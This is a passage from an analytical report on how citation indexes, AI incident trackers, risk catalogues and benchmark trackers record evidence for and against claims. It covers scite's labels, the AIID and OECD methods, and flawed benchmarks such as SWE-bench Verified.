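Scite, a commercial service, labels citations using machine learning, which is faster than having people read the papers. Rife, Nicholson and colleagues (2025) explain its three labels in *Reply to Bakker et al*. A citation is "supporting" if the citing paper presents new evidence that agrees with the cited paper, and "contrasting" if it presents new evidence that disagrees. Everything else is "mentioning", including praise and criticism without new evidence. In one of their examples, a sentence that calls Andrew Wakefield's paper linking vaccination to autism "now-discredited" counts as a mention because it offers no contrary data.

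The scite classifier labels most citations as mentions. An AI researcher quoted in *Scite*, a 2021 review in a library journal, explains that the classifier "is trained to be cautious". The review also notes that scite displays a confidence level for each label, which the published data models lack.

Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2023), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of scite, a Smart Citation Index*, compared scite's labels with their own for 98 citations of retracted papers, which journals have withdrawn. The citations came from systematic reviews, which collect and assess all the studies on a question.

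| Label | scite | Human readers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | 2 | 42 |
| Mentioning | 96 | 39 |
| Contrasting | 0 | 17 |

Rife and colleagues, who all work for scite's owner and hold shares in it, reply that the test used different definitions. The librarians, Bakker, Theis-Mahon and Brown (2025), respond in *Authors’ Reply to Rife et al* that they chose "supporting" when a review had assessed the retracted study and included its data, and "contrasting" when a review treated the study as unreliable. They add that one of the company's counterexamples appears to concern an unretracted paper. They accept that retracted papers in pharmacy reviews are an unusual sample.

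Scite and the librarians labelled support in opposite directions. Scite labels whether the citing paper's evidence supports the cited paper, while the librarians labelled whether the cited study's data supported the review that cited it. The test therefore doesn't measure how often scite breaks its own rules, and an independent test using scite's definitions would measure that better. But anyone who used scite to find reviews that relied on a retracted study would have missed nearly all of them. A support link has to show which item is the evidence and which is the claim.

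### How citations built a false impression of support

A label based only on the citing sentence also depends on that sentence being accurate. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced how researchers had cited evidence for the claim that muscle fibres in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, contain abnormal amounts of β amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg found 242 papers that discussed the claim, with 675 citations for their statements about it, and labelled each citation supportive, neutral or critical. A second researcher checked the extracted text and citations for 17% of the papers, including all those with original data.

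Four papers with supportive data, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to the original data. Six papers whose data weakened or refuted the claim received the other 6%. Three of those six came from independent laboratories and covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the other seven, out of the thousands of fibres in a typical sample. The laboratory behind the supportive papers also wrote two of the neglected ones, so dislike of rival laboratories doesn't explain the neglect.

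Review articles spread the claim further. Greenberg counted 220,553 chains of supportive citations, and 95% of them passed through four reviews by the same research group. That number is less striking than it sounds, because chains multiply quickly when reviews cite each other. The count of individual citations, 636 supportive and 21 critical, is easier to interpret.

Some citations also misrepresented the evidence. One study found no β amyloid or related protein in three of five patients, and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two, but three later papers cited it as confirmation. Other authors presented as fact the hypothesis that β amyloid appeared before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for statements about this timing led to papers that didn't discuss it.

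Greenberg then simulated a network in which authors who cited supportive papers also cited the equivalent critical ones. Five of the six neglected papers became leading authorities. This suggests selective citation was enough to create the appearance of agreement, although the simulation doesn't show whether the claim is true.

The study covers one claim, chosen because many people believed it, so it can't show how common the problem is. But others have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes a network of studies on surgery for cancer that has spread to the lungs. One paper in that network questioned the operation and received only two citations.

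A curator of AI claims who copied citations from paper introductions would reproduce the same distortions. It is safer to trace each citation back to a paper with data and label that data, regardless of how many reviews repeat it.

### Retracted papers

People still cite papers after they are retracted. *Retractions of publications on central nervous system tumors* found that researchers kept citing 462 of 515 retracted papers on tumours of the brain and nervous system, about 90%. The median delay before retraction was more than two years, long enough for other work to build on the results. *Analysis of Retractions in Nursing from Publications Between 2000 and 2024* counted 5,693 citations of retracted nursing papers, 47% of them at least a year after the retraction. AI research has the problem too, and *Artificial intelligence in the retraction spotlight* reports that 51% of the retracted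 AI papers it examined had citation rates above the average for their field.

These totals don't show how authors used the papers, which some may have cited as warnings. The librarians' labels are more informative, showing that in 42 of their 98 cases a review had used the retracted study as part of its evidence. If a review came out before the retraction, its writers aren't to blame, but its conclusion still rests partly on withdrawn data.

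A retraction is an objection to the evidence item, so a database can record it once, on that item, and display it beside every link between that item and a claim. Curators should keep the links so that readers who remember the study can see what happened to it. They should not change "supports" to "challenges", because a retraction isn't evidence against the claim.

### Wikidata's ranks

Wikidata, a free database that anyone can edit, has a simpler way to keep disputed statements. Editors can rank a statement as preferred, normal or deprecated. A simple search returns the preferred value if there is one and the normal values if there isn't. It never returns deprecated values, but they stay in the record. Wikidata has two attributions for the painting *Madonna with the Blue Diadem*. The attribution to Gianfrancesco Penni is ranked preferred, and the earlier one to Raphael is ranked normal.

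*On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* examined how editors use the ranks. In a random sample of about 1.2 million items, editors had deprecated 721,870 statements but given a reason for only 1.24% of them. Editors are supposed to deprecate statements that were never correct, but some also deprecate statements that used to be true, such as a print's former copyright status. Without a reason, readers can't tell whether a statement was always wrong or became outdated. That would matter for AI claims, because "this model can't write working exploits" might have been wrong from the start or true until an update.

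Wikidata editors also seem to record few disputes. Discarded attributions made up 8.5% of the total in RKD, a specialist database of Dutch art, but 0.13% in Wikidata for paintings from a similar period. The paintings were different, so part of the gap could reflect a real difference in how often attributions were discarded. Deletions may also contribute. An editor complained on Wikimedia Phabricator, a site for reporting software problems, that most new users don't notice the ranks and delete statements instead of deprecating them.

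The study proposes that Wikidata require a reason for every preferred or deprecated rank, and add a separate scale of certainty with five or seven steps. A database of AI risk claims could easily copy both. But a rank records a judgment about a claim without showing which evidence led to it, so it can't replace a support link.

### Claims without a fixed form

Genetic databases can assign each type of evidence a standard strength because their claims are so alike. Nearly all state that a certain variant causes a certain condition, and the same few types of evidence recur for millions of variants. Claims about AI vary much more. A honeypot test may be strong evidence about what one model does under pressure but very weak evidence about what future models will do, so no standard strength would suit both claims.

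People can fill in even a fixed form incorrectly. Some variants in the gene APOB can cause high cholesterol, and others can cause low cholesterol. *The Spectrum of Genetic Causes of Familial Hypercholesterolemia Phenotype* reports that laboratories had wrongly submitted more than 60% of the APOB variants in ClinVar under both conditions. Someone looking up evidence for one condition could have found records that belonged to the other.

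Some narrow AI claims could have a fixed form, such as "model M does B in at least N% of trials of test T". Curators could apply standard rules to those and judge broader claims about risk individually. They would also need to work faster than geneticists, because a company may replace an AI model before anyone resolves a disagreement about it. A genetic variant stays the same while laboratories wait years for more patients.

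## Databases in use: AI incident trackers

Most entries in AI incident trackers begin as news stories. Whoever adds a story has to decide which event it is about and whether AI helped to cause the harm. Neither the submission form of the AI Incident Database nor the published method of the OECD's monitor provides a place to record whether the story supports or disputes the account of the event.

### How a story gets in

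The AI Incident Database (AIID) opened to the public in 2020. Its numbering had reached incident 1470 by the end of April 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). Contributors submit news stories, court filings and social media posts, and human editors decide what to do with them.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the rules that the database's editors follow. An *incident* is an event in which AI is implicated in alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment. To decide whether AI is implicated, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. AI doesn't have to be the main cause. But if a company collects employee data for an AI project and the data leaks because ordinary access controls fail, the leak isn't an AI incident, because AI didn't contribute to it.

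An event counts as near harm only if luck or outside help prevented the harm. A robot moving dangerously until a worker cuts the power counts, but a robot detecting the fault and shutting itself down usually doesn't.

The AIID has two further categories. An *issue* is a harm that has yet to occur or be detected, such as a weakness that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has exploited. A *variant* is a separate event with the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm as a known incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed both after editors had built up a backlog of reports that didn't fit. At least nine of these concerned facial recognition at Israeli checkpoints, where nobody had yet reported that the system had misidentified a Palestinian. The editors could have counted the loss of privacy as the harm, but human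 guards might have caused much the same loss without the software. Calling the reports an issue kept them in the database without deciding whether the system had caused harm. The label doesn't show that this was in dispute, though, since it also covers weaknesses that nobody disputes.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a much more automated tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI "directly or indirectly" leads to harm. This covers harm to health, human rights, property, communities or the environment, as well as disruption of critical infrastructure. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

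A news service called Event Registry groups articles about the same event. In the process the OECD described in 2025, language models read a summary of each event and labelled the event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. They then labelled the individual articles, and the most common article label replaced the event's original label. For example, if the models labelled an event an incident but labelled two of its three articles hazards, the event's label changed to hazard.

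The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository indexes similar public reports using different methods. Its name suggests a wider scope, which could include automation that doesn't use AI and controversies that caused no harm.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker takes its reports from the AIID and doesn't search for incidents itself. MIT's *How is AI harming us?* describes how a language model sorts these reports by risk, cause and severity, partly with categories from MIT's catalogue of AI risks. The tracker therefore relies on the AIID editors' decisions about which events involved AI.

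| Tracker | Size in 2026 | Who groups reports into events | Who decides that AI was implicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Incident numbers up to 1470 in April | Human editors | Human editors |
| OECD monitor | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards | A news service and a language model | Language models |
| MIT tracker | 1,600 incidents | The AIID's editors | The AIID's editors |

The OECD's figures come from *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The paper says that the AIID and the OECD monitor probably draw on many of the same sources. The OECD's method splits and duplicates events more often, so its larger total doesn't mean that it has found six times as many.

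### Reports that disagree

Suppose a newspaper reports that Sift, the fictional hiring program, rejected a well-qualified woman, and the employer replies that a human recruiter turned her down before Sift processed her application. Both reports concern the same event, so the AIID's editors would attach them to the same incident number.

The submission form has fields for each report's address, title, authors, dates and text, the incident number, and whether the report describes an incident or an issue. It has no field for whether the report alleges the event or disputes it. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to create or update the incident "that the report supports", which poorly describes the employer's reply. Someone who saw only that the incident had two reports could easily think the second confirmed the first.

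The AIID deliberately grouped reports that disagreed. Incident 3, for example, contained 18 reports on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes (McGregor, 2020, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*). People disagreed about how far technology or human error was to blame, and McGregor wanted readers to see several points of view. Incidents had no titles at first, partly because the companies and charities involved would have struggled to agree on them.

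Incidents now have titles, and editors add words like "allegedly" and "reportedly" when the facts are in dispute. Readers can't tell from these words which part of the title is in doubt. In "Sift Allegedly Rejected Woman Because of Her Sex", the doubt could be about whether Sift made the decision, whether the woman's sex was the reason, or whether she was rejected at all.

One direction for the whole report wouldn't be enough either. In its reply, the employer accepts that the woman was rejected but denies that Sift rejected her. An incident involves several claims, including that the event happened, that AI helped to cause it and that somebody suffered harm. Atherton and McGregor already tell editors to ask whether each source establishes the AI involvement, the harm and the date. If the form stored the answers, each report could have a direction for each claim, and editors would have little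 extra to work out.

Editors would also have to choose which claim the evidence is judged against. The AIID records public allegations and doesn't rule on whether they are true. The employer's reply challenges the claim that Sift rejected the woman, but not the claim that a newspaper alleged this, which is true whether or not Sift rejected her. A researcher who treats an AIID entry as proof that Sift rejected her is relying on a judgement that the editors did not make.

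When later reporting undermines an incident, for example by showing that a forensic report behind it was forged, the editors can revise, reclassify or remove the entry. Removal keeps a false story out of the statistics, but it would be more useful to keep the entry and add a notice that it has been discredited, as is done with retracted papers.

The AI Incident Database's *Apps and Summaries* lists a page of flagged reports that may have problems. It also lists views of the data by place of publication, reporting delay and text similarity, but no view that separates reports disputing an incident from reports alleging it.

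Experts currently match new reports to incidents by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes ranking existing incidents by how similar they are in meaning to the new report. A good ranking would correctly group the employer's reply with the newspaper story, because both mention the same woman, job and program. It would do this whether the employer denied or admitted the claim, so better matching software won't show whether a report supports or challenges a claim.

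The OECD's process could filter out evidence against an incident as off-topic. A language model would probably label an article that found no role for AI "unrelated", and the OECD describes the labelling as a way to make sure that all articles are relevant. An agency story printed by ten newspapers may also get ten votes, against one for a reporter who checked the facts, unless the news service removes the copies.

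Corrections also tend to arrive late. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the monitor is likely to misclassify later articles as separate events. So a denial published in the second week could be entered as a new event or left out, while the original allegation stays unchanged.

### What the AIID's editors found difficult

Some of the AIID's editors have written about the limits of their method. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed a collection of more than 750 incidents and picked out cases where the rules were hard to apply. They describe four kinds of problem, but because they looked for hard cases, their review can't show how common these problems are.

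Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud over childcare benefits, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the algorithm came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, because some of the children went into foster care. Editors have to choose whether to record one incident for the whole scandal or one for each family. The choice affects every link, because a letter to one family may be strong evidence about that family but weak evidence about the scheme.

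The same AI system can fail thousands of people in nearly the same way. Investigators sometimes group car crashes together without giving details that distinguish them. Variants were meant to help with such repeated failures, but an editor can't tell whether two crashes had similar causes if nobody has reported the causes.

**Harm to society.** One incident concerns a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election. It is hard to identify any person the recommendations harmed, but their effect on public debate could still be serious.

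Outsiders rarely know how an AI system was built or set up. Companies know more, but they may not have kept adequate logs, or the logs may have been destroyed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps in this knowledge.

Paeth and colleagues include AI's causal role among the things that may be unknowable. To know whether Sift caused a rejection, one would need to know what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe. They call the answer "unattainable".

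That is right if the answer has to be certain, but under their own test, editors only have to judge whether the harm would *probably* have happened anyway. Evidence can help with that. For example, Sift's role would be more doubtful if the employer had rejected women just as often before buying it. An editor could record a probability, or at least a rough level of confidence, without claiming to know what would have happened without Sift.

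The AIID has no standard field for this. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that its core editing method "does not explicitly address such uncertainty", and leave it to people who add further labels. The October 2026 rules suggest that editors use a notes field when AI involvement is disputed, but the notes are optional free text, so researchers can't reliably use them to exclude incidents with a doubtful AI role.

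### Labels added afterwards

Other groups can classify the AIID's incidents using their own sets of categories, called taxonomies. The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers what an AI system was for, what techniques it used and what technical fault led to the harm. By 2024, annotators had applied it to 188 incidents.

The annotators mark each label "known" or "potential". They also record the passage from the report they relied on and their reasons. For Sift, an annotator might enter "biased training data" as a potential failure, quote a sentence about the employer's past hiring, and explain that programs trained on hiring records often copy the bias in them. If the employer later published the training data, another expert could check the reasoning and change the label to "known".

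This is the closest the AIID comes to recording confidence in a label, and the quotation and reasons are probably more useful than the mark itself. "Potential" could cover anything from a near certainty to a guess. The mark also applies to a fact about the incident, such as its technical cause, rather than to a link between a report and a claim. If two reports disagree about the cause, one mark has to cover both. The taxonomy also fits badly where nothing malfunctioned, as when someone uses working software to make a fake video of a politician.

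The other main taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as an injury or a financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* also distinguishes harm that occurred from harm that may occur. By 2024 the taxonomy covered 214 incidents.

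According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, two annotators classify each incident independently before others review their work. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it, partly because people have different cultural and personal experiences. They don't give a rate of agreement, so it is hard to judge how serious the problem is. Intangible harm is especially difficult to classify because an annotator often can't tell whether it happened or only might have.

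Some of this disagreement is useful information. If one annotator thinks a rejected applicant's rights were violated and another doesn't, their disagreement shows readers that the case is open to interpretation. Readers can't see this if the database publishes only the label the annotators eventually settled on. It could publish both original labels beside the final one.

MIT's tracker uses a language model for similar work. It grew out of a tool that *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) presented as a proof of concept. For each incident, the model lists possible causes and rates severity in ten categories of harm. One version of the tracker, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, also showed an assessment of "information quality/confidence in analysis". That label combines information quality with confidence in the analysis, which need separate fields, much as strength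 and label confidence do.

In a pilot, MIT compared the model's ratings with the consensus of human experts on ten incidents (*AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update*, 2026). That sample may be large enough to reveal a badly worded category, but it is too small to measure how often the model is wrong. MIT intended the pilot to prepare for a larger study.

### Counting incidents

People often use incident counts as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. In TIME, for example, Booth (2026) cited AIID figures to show that reports of incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that by October the 2025 total had passed the total for 2024.

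Mengesha and colleagues, who include people from both the AIID and MIT, warn that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how much people use AI, and how often each use causes harm. A rising count supports the claim "journalists are reporting more AI incidents". It supports "AI is becoming more dangerous to use" only if reporting habits and the amount of AI use haven't changed much, but AI use has grown enormously.

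Their example of the problem is conversations in which American users talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They searched both databases for cases in which the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. In the OECD monitor, matching entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the topic, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

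The AIID had far fewer matching entries, 2 in 2024 and 12 in 2025. A language model estimated how many instances of harm each entry described, and the estimated total rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all the increase came from two general stories. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. That number is relevant, but it doesn't count the harmful replies that Mengesha and colleagues were looking for, because a user can show such signs and receive a good answer.

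They then made their own estimates from figures for chatbot use and OpenAI's data on its models' replies.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Share with such a reply | 60% | 33% | Nearly halved |

According to these figures, total harm grew while the average conversation became safer. They therefore support the claim that "chatbots give more harmful replies about suicide than they used to" but challenge the claim that "a chatbot is more likely than before to give a harmful reply".

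The shares are probably too high because OpenAI measured its models on especially challenging conversations, and Mengesha and colleagues applied the results to all conversations on the subject and to other companies' chatbots. The downward trend is more believable than the 60%, though it isn't certain. Using their own rough allowances for error, they give a 59% probability to their conclusion that use grew while harm per use fell, 32% to "unclassifiable" and 10% to harm per use having risen.

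The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* treats the monitor's data as a record of media coverage and describes which themes are receiving more or less of it. This more modest claim avoids part of the difficulty.

Atherton and McGregor tell researchers that a lack of records for a country or an industry is not evidence that it has no incidents. How much a missing record shows depends on how likely an incident would have been to reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues list six steps: someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI's part in it, make a record and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by the database and fall within its scope. A fatal crash involving a driverless car in the United States would almost certainly be recorded, so a month without one in the AIID would be fairly strong evidence that there was none. But a credit-scoring program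 that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English would probably never appear.

### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, technical failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. Many people wondered whether AI was involved. The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack. Microsoft said that its outage did not stem from AI. But there was an indirect link, because organisations were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had discovered, and hurried patches can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed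 such patching for the NSA's outage.

Under the AIID's rules, an outage counts as an AI incident only if AI is implicated and the outage has serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care or causing a large financial loss. Complaints alone are not enough, however many there are. The table shows how the AIID and the OECD monitor would probably file each part of the story.

| Part of the story | AIID | OECD monitor |
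|---|---|---|
| Grounded flights | Out of scope: serious consequences, but no known role for AI | Unrelated, for the same reason |
| Microsoft 365 outage | Out of scope: Microsoft denies that AI was involved | Unrelated |
| NSA outage | Probably out of scope without documented consequences | Possibly an incident |
| Danger that hurried patches will cause more outages | Issue | Hazard |

The NSA's outage is the hardest to classify. An AIID editor would ask whether it would have happened without AI. If nobody would otherwise have found the flaw, there would have been no patch and no outage, so AI passes the test. If a human expert would have found it, the NSA would have rushed out the same patch with the same result, so AI fails the test. The rules don't specify which alternative to assume. In unclear cases, they call for editors to preserve the report and ask for an editorial review rather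 than guess.

The OECD's definition is broader because it includes indirect harm and the disruption of critical infrastructure. If the director is right, using AI to find flaws indirectly led to the outage, but it is unclear whether an intelligence agency's network counts as critical infrastructure under the definition. A language model would have to classify it, probably from articles that covered several outages at once. The outages were also spread over about a week, longer than the monitor's four-day window, so one story might have become several entries.

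AIAAIC might count the outages as a controversy if the public suspected AI, even wrongly. MIT's tracker would include them only if the AIID did.

None of these filings would show which claim the officials' statement was evidence for. With support links, a curator could record the statement as challenging the claim "a single AI-driven attack caused the outages". The strength of this evidence would depend on how thoroughly investigators had looked, since a week is a short time to examine so many networks. The director's explanation would support a different claim, "flaws found by AI contributed to at least one outage". The curator could also link Microsoft's denial to the claim that AI caused the Microsoft outage, noting that the company was speaking about its own product. If the AIID left the outages out, someone searching for them a year later would not learn that people had suspected AI,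 or that officials had looked for a connection and found none.

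## Databases in use: AI risk catalogues, evaluation trackers and claim wikis

Incident trackers record events that somebody says have happened, but many claims about AI risk concern harms that haven't happened yet or what AI models can do. For evidence on these claims, people turn to risk catalogues, evaluation trackers and claim wikis, which all link their entries to sources. Only the links in claim wikis are close to being support links, though readers can easily mistake the others for support links too.

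### What an entry in a risk catalogue records

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team built MIT's catalogue of AI risks, which has the same name. Their search for documents that propose a general scheme for classifying AI risks returned 17,288 articles. They screened 7,945 of these, using software that put the most promising first, then read 91 in full and kept 43. Experts later recommended 122 more documents, of which 31 qualified, for a total of 74. The site's home page gives a total of 65 frameworks, probably because nobody has added the nine announced in MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

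The team copied the name, description and page number of each risk from these documents, producing 1,725 entries. They sorted the entries by cause and by kind of harm. The cause categories cover whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether it is done on purpose, and whether it happens before or after the system goes into use. The harm categories cover seven domains, such as privacy and security, divided into 24 subdomains.

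Coders had to classify each risk as the source presented it, without guessing at the intended meaning. One person coded each entry and discussed it with the team where necessary. Nobody has tested whether people outside the team would choose the same categories.

Suppose page 12 of one of the documents says "recruitment software may discriminate against women". A coder would record the risk type as unfair discrimination, the cause as AI and the timing as after deployment. Every field could be correct even if no recruitment program had ever discriminated against anyone. The entry is excellent evidence that the document mentions this risk, which anyone can check on that page, but very weak evidence that the risk is real.

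The listing of a risk in such a scheme is weak evidence that the risk is real, because people who write these schemes try to be complete and will probably list a risk whether or not it is serious. If 90% of them would list a real risk and 80% would list an imaginary one, the likelihood ratio is only 1.125, and a reader who started at 50% should move to 53%. Ten independent documents that list the risk would give a ratio of about 3.2, but the documents aren't independent, since authors borrow from earlier schemes. Slattery and colleagues mention that their collection contains several similar schemes from related papers.

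The selection rules also excluded documents about a single kind of risk. A general scheme that mentions bias in recruitment software in one line would qualify over a careful experiment on that bias. This suits a catalogue of classification schemes, but it leaves out much of the most direct evidence.

The catalogue's percentages also need careful reading, because they are shares of entries and, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge, the catalogue does not record how likely or severe each risk is. In the coded entries, AI systems cause 42% of the risks and humans cause 38%, while 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use technical standards to address the 42% of risks that come from the actions of AI systems, but a single entry could describe anything from a minor nuisance to the end of civilisation. A low count is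 not evidence against a risk either. Only 7% of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, but this may just be because such systems are new.

For severity, MIT has its expert ranking, which is evidence of what experts believe.

Curators can usually turn one entry into several different claims. For example, "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" could become the claim that a language model can reveal personal data from its training text, that models in public use have done so, or that this happens often enough to harm many people. A laboratory demonstration would prove the first claim but only weakly support the other two.

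*Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*, from the MIT AI Risk Repository, describes a tool that combines the MIT team's collections. A user can choose a type of risk and see the matching risks, incidents and governance documents side by side. This helps users find material, but the items have only their subject in common. Beside an entry on discrimination, a user might find a law on recruitment software and an incident in which Sift, the fictional hiring program, allegedly rejected a woman. The incident may support a claim about Sift, depending on what happened. The law shows that legislators were worried. A curator could treat such a page as a list of evidence to assess and mark every item "not yet assessed".

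### A graph that keeps contradictions

A database built from research papers can also store what the papers found. *A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) covers 780 papers about attacks on AI models and defences against them. A program reads the papers and extracts relations such as "this defence mitigates that attack". It accepts a relation only if it can attach a verbatim sentence from the paper.

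Papers often disagree about whether a defence works. If one reports that a defence stops an attack and another reports that the attack gets past it, the graph keeps both relations, each with its quotation, rather than merging them. This is better because both papers may be right. The attackers may have improved their method in the meantime, or the two teams may have tested different models. Readers can use the quotations to go back to the papers and find out.

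Experts checked the program's work on a sample of 600 possible relations. Of the relations it extracted, 92% were correct. Its F1 score, which combines this figure with the share of correct relations it found, was 0.84, so that share was about 77%.

The missing relations could distort the graph's main statistic, that 73% of attacks have at least one verified defence with no conflicting evidence. If the program missed a sentence about an attack getting past a defence, the defence would wrongly appear uncontested. The program could also miss a defence that works, which could make the figure too low.

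Here too, "verified" means only that a quotation confirms a paper says the defence works. The quotation doesn't show whether the defence was tested well or whether anyone else has repeated the test.

### Scores without claims

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing AI models, and an evaluation tracker collects the scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows the progress of AI, runs a public hub that combines its own test results with results from other sources. Each outside result links to its source. For its own tests, Epoch AI publishes the settings and, in most cases, a full log of the model's answers. Few of the databases described so far document the origin of their data this well.

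The hub doesn't state which claims the scores are evidence for, and the obvious guess can be wrong. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice science test on which random guessing would score 25%. Yi-34B-Chat, an older model, averaged 15%. Epoch AI explains that models lose points when they don't write their answers in the required format. The low score is therefore better evidence that the model often ignores formatting instructions than that it knows little science, even though the test was meant to measure science knowledge.

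Scores also depend on how testers run the test. When a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, its reported score on GPQA Diamond was 65%, but Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs. Epoch AI believes different settings caused the gap but couldn't find out which ones, because testers often don't publish theirs. In a later comparison by Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, one model's scores on this test ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the configuration. A five-point lead for one model over another may therefore mean nothing if different people tested them. The target proposition should include the settings, as in "with these instructions, this model answers 74% of the questions correctly".

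People then stretch the claim further. The Oxford Internet Institute gives the example of a model that does well on multiple-choice medical exams. People might claim that it has a doctor's expertise, although exams test only a small part of what doctors do. The score strongly supports "this model can answer medical exam questions" but only weakly supports "this model can treat patients". A tracker that stores only the score leaves readers to choose between these claims. Scorecards that grade AI companies on safety can be even harder to interpret, because one grade may combine test scores, published policies and the graders' opinions.

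### A test that lost its value

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems. A model reads a description of a fault in a program and tries to repair the code, and hidden tests check whether the repair works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing the bad ones. For over a year, AI companies routinely quoted their scores on it when they released new models.

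In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other companies to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, one of which is that many of the hidden tests are faulty. Engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a specific function name that the description never mentioned, so most correct repairs would fail.

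The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems the auditors checked, which they deliberately chose for their difficulty. They found about 82 faulty problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5–10%, though it may have counted different kinds of errors. If no model could legitimately pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%.

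OpenAI's other reason is that some of the problems were in the models' training data. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce details of certain problems or their solutions. While working on one problem, an OpenAI model recalled a parameter from the software's later release notes. The hidden tests required this parameter, but the problem description didn't mention it.

Faulty tests lower a model's score and memorised answers raise it, so nobody can tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low.

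OpenAI's objection is an undercutter. The inference from a slightly higher score to the claim "this model is a better programmer" fails, but a certain model did score 80.9%, and a tracker has no reason to change that number. A tracker that stores only scores, however, has no link between score and claim to attach the objection to. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and keeps the results available. This is a sensible solution for a tracker, but it is crude because the label applies equally to everything people might infer from the scores.

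OpenAI's criticism applies only to models near the top of the scale, and OpenAI still thinks the benchmark was a strong signal of progress when it was new. A rise from 20% to 70% would be fairly good evidence that models had improved, even if memorization explained part of it, but a rise from 78% to 81% would be almost worthless as evidence. With support links, a curator could attach the objection only to the inference from the smaller rise.

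The page also shows why scores need version numbers. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software through which models read and edit the code, then tested important models again. Their scores rose significantly, although the models were the same. Epoch AI gave the new results a new version number and removed the old ones from its default graph. Otherwise readers could have thought the models had improved.

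OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, because its models compete on them. But it found that its own models were among those exposed to the answers, and it published examples that others can check. It recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but in a later audit it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

Faulty questions in a benchmark weaken some claims based on its scores more than others. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI warned on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a corrected version in June, after an audit had addressed errors in 42% of them. All the models scored higher on the new version, but their order stayed much the same. The old scores were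 therefore poor evidence for claims that a model could solve only a certain number of the problems, but reasonably good evidence for claims that one model was better at them than another.

### Able to do it, or sure to do it

A single experiment can support one claim about a model and challenge a similar-sounding one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people would find easy. For one question, the model has to count how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, so the researchers could check whether a model that got one right also got the others right.

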